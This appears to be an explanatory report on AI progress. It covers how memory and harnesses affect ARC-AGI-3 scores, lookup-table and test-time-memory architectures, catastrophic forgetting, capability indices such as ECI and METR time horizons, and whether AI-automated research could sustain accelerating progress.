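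Fox and colleagues also tested whether agents improve over repeated attempts at NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death is permanent. After five attempts, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with a log that carried over between attempts and 13.5% without it. A best score can rise with more attempts even without learning, so the evidence of learning is the gap between the two agents, which was small on the first attempt. Some of that gap may reflect familiarity with one dungeon, because all five attempts used the same random seed.

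### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 games, published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

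For each level, the score is based on

(human actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An agent that needs 40 actions where the human baseline is 20 gets 25%, so repeating experiments because it has forgotten their results costs it dearly.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
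| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Both harnesses ran the same weights, so the gap can't come from better training. Astra could evidently work out nearly all of these games, but the Standard harness lowered its score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum.

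Memory may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI gave no separate scores for the two changes. It also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so a harness that discards the reasoning both removes information and puts the models in an unfamiliar situation. To separate these effects, ARC Prize could test each setting alone and compare the hidden reasoning with a readable summary of equal length.

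Better context management didn't make Sol as good as Astra, so training mattered too. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a gap of 55 points. TNW notes that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% reflects a difference in harnesses as well as this difference between models.

Other companies have reported similar jumps. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from Strands Agents, reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with a log, files and code tools. The model's score on the official leaderboard is 30.16%, but Strands Agents appears to have used the 25 public games, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. ARC Prize also says that scores with code tools measure the model and its tools together, because the people it tested had no such tools.

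None of these results show lasting learning after deployment. Astra worked out a game's rules while playing, but its weights did not change, so without the saved text it would have to work them out again.

### Looking up stored phrases

A transformer's weights hold an enormous number of facts, but retrieving them takes computation. According to one analysis, a model needs about six layers to process "Diana, Princess of Wales", interpreting it first as a place, then as a title, and finally as a particular person. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design developed at DeepSeek and Peking University that looks up such phrases in a table.

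At each position, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens, and a fixed formula converts each group into row numbers in a table. The model reads those rows and multiplies the result by a gate value between 0 and 1. This value falls toward 0 when the result doesn't suit the context, for example because two unrelated phrases share a row. Enlarging the table adds almost no computation. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, software can fetch the rows in advance from cheap memory. Fetching from a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed the model by less than 3%.

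To test the design, the researchers replaced 17 of the 72 routed experts in a 26.7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with a 5.7-billion-parameter table. Both versions used 3.8 billion parameters per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The version with the table scored 60.4% on MMLU, compared with 57.4% for the version without it, and 55.9% compared with 50.9% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. It gained only 0.2 points on PopQA, which asks for facts about subjects that are often obscure.

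These results suggest that Engram mostly frees early layers for other work and adds little to the model's store of rare facts. The fifth layer of the Engram model resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the ordinary model. Engram also improved the use of long inputs. After both models were extended to 32,768 tokens with YaRN, an Engram model scored 97.0% on a test of finding several facts at once, while an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss scored 84.2%.

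A larger table does not always improve a model. In smaller experiments, loss was lowest when the table received 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. A larger share left too few experts, which weakened the model's reasoning. Adding rows without removing experts kept lowering the loss, but a table of 18.5 billion parameters raised scores on most benchmarks and lowered them on some, including a programming test. The researchers attribute the lower scores to too little training, though the Qwen team saw a similar pattern with its own table.

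### Weights that change while the model reads

Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google published at the end of 2024, adds a small neural network that trains itself as the model reads. For each token, this network M tries to predict a value v from a key k, and its error is ‖M(k) − v‖². It then updates its weights:

M(t) = (1 − α)·M(t−1) + S(t), where S(t) = η·S(t−1) − θ·(gradient of the error)

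The α term makes old content fade, η carries over part of the previous update, and θ sets the size of the new step. For a single stored number, if the network returns 5 where the text supplies 8, the gradient is 2 × (5 − 8) = −6. With θ at 0.1, and no fading or carry-over, the stored value moves to 5.6. Larger errors cause larger updates, so surprising text changes the stored values more.

Titans resembles Gated DeltaNet, but its memory is a network with several layers, which can store more complicated relations than Gated DeltaNet's single matrix. Google reported that Titans could find facts in more than two million tokens, but the models it tested had fewer than a billion parameters. In a later independent reimplementation, Titans didn't always beat established designs, although the memory network consistently helped. In 2025 Google followed Titans with Hope, in which different parts of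 the memory update at different speeds, and tested it at up to 1.3 billion parameters.

Although these designs change some weights, they mostly serve the same purpose as a context window. The memory compresses the current text, and the software normally resets it before the next one, which is easier than keeping the changes permanently.

### Why models forget

Developers can continue training a finished model on new material, but this tends to damage what it already knows. Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this "catastrophic" forgetting in small networks in 1989. Suppose a model has two weights, both 1, and gives a correct answer on an old task when they add up to 2. A new task requires the first weight to be 3. Training on the new task alone raises the first weight and leaves the second at 1, so the sum becomes 4 and the old answer is wrong. Weights of 3 and −1 would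 satisfy both tasks, but training only on the new data never changes the second weight. Developers can mix in old data to correct it, but then each update takes more compute.

Another approach is to change fewer weights. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught new facts to a model with a large table of memory slots. They updated only the slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. Scores on an older question-answering test fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they trained all the weights and 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods. This is among the clearest results published so far, but the model was small and the test covered isolated facts, which are easier to keep apart than skills.

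Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on examples, even when both reach the same score on the new task. The further the model's answers to the new task moved from its original ones, measured by KL divergence, the more it forgot. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it tends to change them less.

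Even if a model could keep learning after deployment without losing earlier abilities, it would be awkward to sell. Providers would lose much of the saving from batching requests if every user had a different model, although adding a small set of weights for each user to a shared model reduces this problem. Each update also creates a model that nobody has tested for safety, and a lasting change based on false or malicious input would be harder to find and delete than a line in a file of saved notes.

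### Is continual learning the missing component?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle to replacing human workers. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes. People improve at a job over months partly through habits and judgement they can't write down. Andrew Ng's suggestion that continuous feedback helps people generalise supports Patel's argument.

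LeCun's comparison with teenage drivers raises a different complaint, that AI systems learn too slowly. Transformer adds that Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles, whereas the article's writer needed 50 supervised hours at the wheel to qualify for a licence. Waymo's system does learn from experience, but it needs vastly more of it than a person does. If slow learning is the main weakness, as Sutskever's remarks about generalisation imply, letting a language model update its weights won't be enough.

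Dario Amodei has said that continual learning may not be needed, because a model can learn a great deal within its context. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read the 750,000 words that fit in a million tokens. For work that leaves a written record, such as programming, the experiments by Fox and colleagues support him. Giving one agent a searchable log nearly doubled its score without changing its weights. The case is weaker when the model has to learn a skill rather than a fact, since finding an old mistake in a log doesn't guarantee that the model will act better next time.

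Longer trials could test this disagreement. A company could have one fixed model do the same job for six months, with a complete log, and measure its error rate on new cases each week. If Amodei is right, errors should keep falling as the log grows, but if Patel is right, they should level off early while a new employee doing the same work keeps improving.

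## What component plateaus do to overall progress

Several components show diminishing returns when each is judged by its own metric. Better tokenizers barely lower the loss of large models, changes to the transformer save little training compute, and gains from reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems level off. Yet the best finished models have improved at a nearly constant rate since 2024. Whether that can continue depends on how the components combine.

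### Three curves and their sum

Suppose three components each add up to 30 points to a model's overall ability, and each follows an S-curve:

gain(t) = 30 / (1 + e^(−1.5·(t − m)))

Here t is time in years and m is the year in which the component has delivered half of its gain. In this made-up example, m is 2 for pretraining, 4 for reinforcement learning and 6 for a later invention.

| Year | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Later invention | Total | Rise over the year |
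|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 24.5 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 30.3 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 45.0 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 29.7 | 24.5 | 5.5 | 59.7 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 15.0 | 73.5 | 13.8 |
| 7 | 30.0 | 29.7 | 24.5 | 84.2 | 10.7 |
| 8 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 88.5 | 4.3 |

From year 3 to year 6, the total rises by about 14 points a year, even though pretraining contributes almost nothing by year 6. Growth then falls sharply because no fourth component follows the third. A fourth component centred on year 8 would have kept the rise in year 7 at nearly 15 points. If it had been centred on year 10, growth would have fallen to about 5 points a year in years 8 and 9 before recovering.

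This slowdown is hard to predict from the total. Someone extrapolating from year 6 would expect another 14 points in each of the next two years, but the actual gains are 10.7 and then 4.3. Watching the newest component doesn't help much either. As *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out, the first half of an S-curve looks like exponential growth, so rapid early gains don't reveal where the ceiling is.

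### When the weakest component sets the limit

For many tasks, multiplying the components' success rates is more realistic than adding their gains, because the value of improving one component depends on the others. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of knowing the facts a task requires, a 60% chance of reasoning correctly and a 50% chance of keeping track of its earlier work. If these chances are independent, it completes 27% of its tasks. Perfect knowledge and reasoning would raise that only to 50%, because the agent would still lose track half the time.

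A plateau in one component then also reduces the gain from improving the others. Raising the agent's reasoning from 60% to 90% adds 13.5 points if its memory stays at 50%, but 24 points if memory is at 90%.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a version for training costs. If training needs two processes and their compute costs add up, overall efficiency A follows

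1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose each process takes half of the compute. Making the second one ten times as efficient improves the whole by 1.8×, and making it a hundred times as efficient improves the whole by 1.98×. No improvement to that process alone can reach 2×. Cunningham and colleagues call the temporary burst of progress a growth spurt.

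The best evidence that the components' contributions multiply comes from reinforcement learning. It can't reward a solution that the base model never finds, and it reached a higher performance ceiling with Khatri and colleagues' larger model. In another example, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but only when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning.

Other evidence suggests that gains from different components add together. Patel and Han found that better data and better model design contributed almost independently to test scores, though only in small models. Finished models also suggest that a component can go years without improving and not hold back overall progress.

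### The record of finished models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It exists because, as Epoch AI notes, a typical benchmark saturates within one to three years. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the technique, which comes from educational testing and allows comparisons between students who took different exams. The expected score on a benchmark is

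score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two choices fix the scale. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index, warns that older scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch AI refits it.

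| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Its later analysis found a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. We would expect this pattern if a new, faster source of improvement had been added to an older, slower one.

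DeepSeek's models show the new curve more directly, because DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as V3. V3 scored 133 in December 2024, R1 scored 140 a month later, and an updated R1 reached 142 in May 2025. The first round of reasoning training therefore added about 7 points, which is more than a year's progress at the old rate, and four more months of work added about 2.

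OpenAI's models support the same conclusion. If the company's loss figures are comparable over time, its base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet the finished models gained 27 points. That would mean pretraining can't have tightly limited overall progress in those years.

OpenAI's base-model loss fell steeply in 2026, so progress on the index should have sped up if reinforcement learning had kept adding as much as before. But from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose by about 16 points a year, barely faster than the earlier trend. Gains from reinforcement learning may already have been shrinking while pretraining made up the difference, or benchmarks may poorly reflect what the better base models added.

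By November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had moved to the top of the index. When Epoch AI tried both on real tasks from its own work, neither met the standard it expects of an employee. That month it also changed the index's statistical method to improve its estimates of uncertainty, so comparing scores from before and after the change requires care. The uncertainty matters most between models with similar scores. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, 159 to 165, almost coincides with that of Claude Fable 5, but the 40-point rise since GPT-4 is far too large to be noise.

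METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, instead measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put GPT-4's at about 4 minutes and GPT-5's at about three and a half hours. The horizon doubled roughly every three months from 2024, although METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. Other analysts have since put the doubling time at about four months.

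In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the task length at which it would fail half the time, at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model passes nearly all the tasks, it is hard to estimate how long they would have to be for it to fail half of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that METR may measure new releases late or skip them. A pause in METR's time-horizon chart could therefore reflect a shortage of long tasks or missing measurements rather than a plateau in the models.

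### Why the same progress can look flat or explosive

By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, which Naam uses, five more points on the index correspond to about one doubling of METR's horizon. A steady 15 points a year would therefore mean about three doublings a year. The table also includes an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a sharpness of 0.2.

| Year | Index | Benchmark score | Log odds of success | Time horizon |
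|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 135 | 5% | −3 | 30 minutes |
| 1 | 150 | 50% | 0 | 4 hours |
| 2 | 165 | 95% | 3 | 32 hours |
| 3 | 180 | 99.8% | 6 | 256 hours |

The log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of success, rise linearly with the index. The benchmark score gains 45 points in each of the first two years and then almost stops rising. The time horizon grows eightfold every year, so its curve steepens sharply on a linear scale. Someone looking only at the score would call the third year a plateau, although the error rate falls that year to about a twentieth of its previous value.

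Analysts often choose a scale on which past progress looks straight. Epoch AI does this when it takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons to test whether progress has accelerated. On that scale, going from 4 minutes to 8 counts as much as going from 8 hours to 16. This is reasonable for detecting a change in trend, but it doesn't show whether the later doubling is worth more. An employer might care little about the first doubling and a lot about the second, because two days of work is hard to delegate in pieces of a few minutes.

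Pachocki claims that as loss nears its floor, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in ability. This claim also depends on the scale used to measure ability. To test it, we would need a unit that isn't derived from the loss.

### Steady gains from exponential inputs

The main objection to this record is that inputs grew exponentially while the index rose in a straight line. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, the total stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, and staff at frontier companies two- to threefold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its annual rate of spending rose ninetyfold, while its best models went from about 120 on the index to 162. Some of that money pays for serving customers rather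 than improving models. Another three years of fourfold annual growth would bring the spending to about $2.6 trillion a year.

Cunningham and colleagues use a figure from Epoch AI's data, a rise in the index of about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. A tenfold increase therefore adds 15 points, about a year of frontier progress, whether it starts from a small amount of compute or a large one. Each doubling still adds as many points as it used to, so each added chip now adds far fewer. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, gaining one point takes about 20 times as much added compute in the third year as in the first.

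The same number gives a rough idea of what would happen if training compute stopped growing. Compute growth of 4.5-fold a year contributes about 10 points a year, and better algorithms contribute another 7 if they triple efficiency every year. The total of 17 is a little above the observed rate. Without growth in compute, the index would rise by 7 points a year at most, and perhaps by much less, since many improvements help more at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found a gain of only 1.5-fold a year at small scale, which would add less than 3 points.

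Epoch AI doesn't dispute that progress has needed exponentially larger inputs. In a report for Google DeepMind, it concluded that companies could probably overcome the obstacles to such growth until 2030. Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more compute. The need for larger inputs therefore doesn't show that progress is about to stop, but it does mean that a steadily rising index isn't evidence that progress could continue if spending halted.

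### Whether AI can take over the work

Progress could depend less on these inputs if AI systems did more of the research themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI automates AI research, the feedback from better AI to faster research could overcome diminishing returns and greatly speed up progress.

Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. He partly cites OpenAI's record of its own research tasks, in which its models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of the year, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and July was no better than the average. By the five-point rule, GPT-5.6 Sol should have managed about four hours on METR's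 tasks.

One weakness of this comparison, which Naam admits, is that the two sets of tasks differ. Researchers may also have given better models harder problems of the same length, which would hide improvement. His other main figure has a similar problem. Naam reports that token use per OpenAI researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If experiments followed a power law in tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times the tokens. But some of the tokens may have made the experiments better rather than more numerous.

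Cunningham and colleagues ask whether each gain in capability leads to enough research to produce the next one. The capability index rises 6.5 points per logarithmic unit of algorithmic efficiency, so one more point requires about 15% more efficiency. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to sustain itself without more staff or compute.

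Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per point. They base this on a report by Anthropic's staff that Claude made them four times as productive when the company's models scored about 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear effect on productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2% to 4% per point. The feedback would then be about 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which is close to Naam's estimate.

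Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9% per point, a point gained from better algorithms eventually leads to another 0.6 points, which lead to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points including the first. At the threshold of 15%, the total would grow without limit.

The threshold would be higher if much of the past growth in efficiency depended on growing compute, because AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips would not get that part of the growth. With the small-scale gain of 1.5× a year, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 42%. Davidson thinks the correction is much smaller, since companies probably compare each method with recent ones. In his hypothetical example, a 3.3× gain shrinks to 2.5× at constant compute, which would raise the threshold only to about 20%.

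Feedback also seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI will probably help some components more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making inference faster, and less with new architectures. Some of the easily checked work has limited room for improvement. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, better software can at most double the speed. AI could therefore cause a burst of progress that slows once these components reach their limits.

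Pachocki expects AI to reach a component with more room to improve, which would be the successor that keeps the total rising in the three-curve example. He bases his forecast for 2027 on the sudden run of mathematics results at OpenAI. He thinks pretraining research could change just as suddenly, because researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable comparison, though, because a computer can check a formal proof with little compute, while testing a new pretraining method takes training runs, and large ones if the method helps only at scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other work outside the final training runs took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. If half the time in a pretraining project goes to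 waiting for experiments, an AI that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed, unless it also found ways to learn more from each run.
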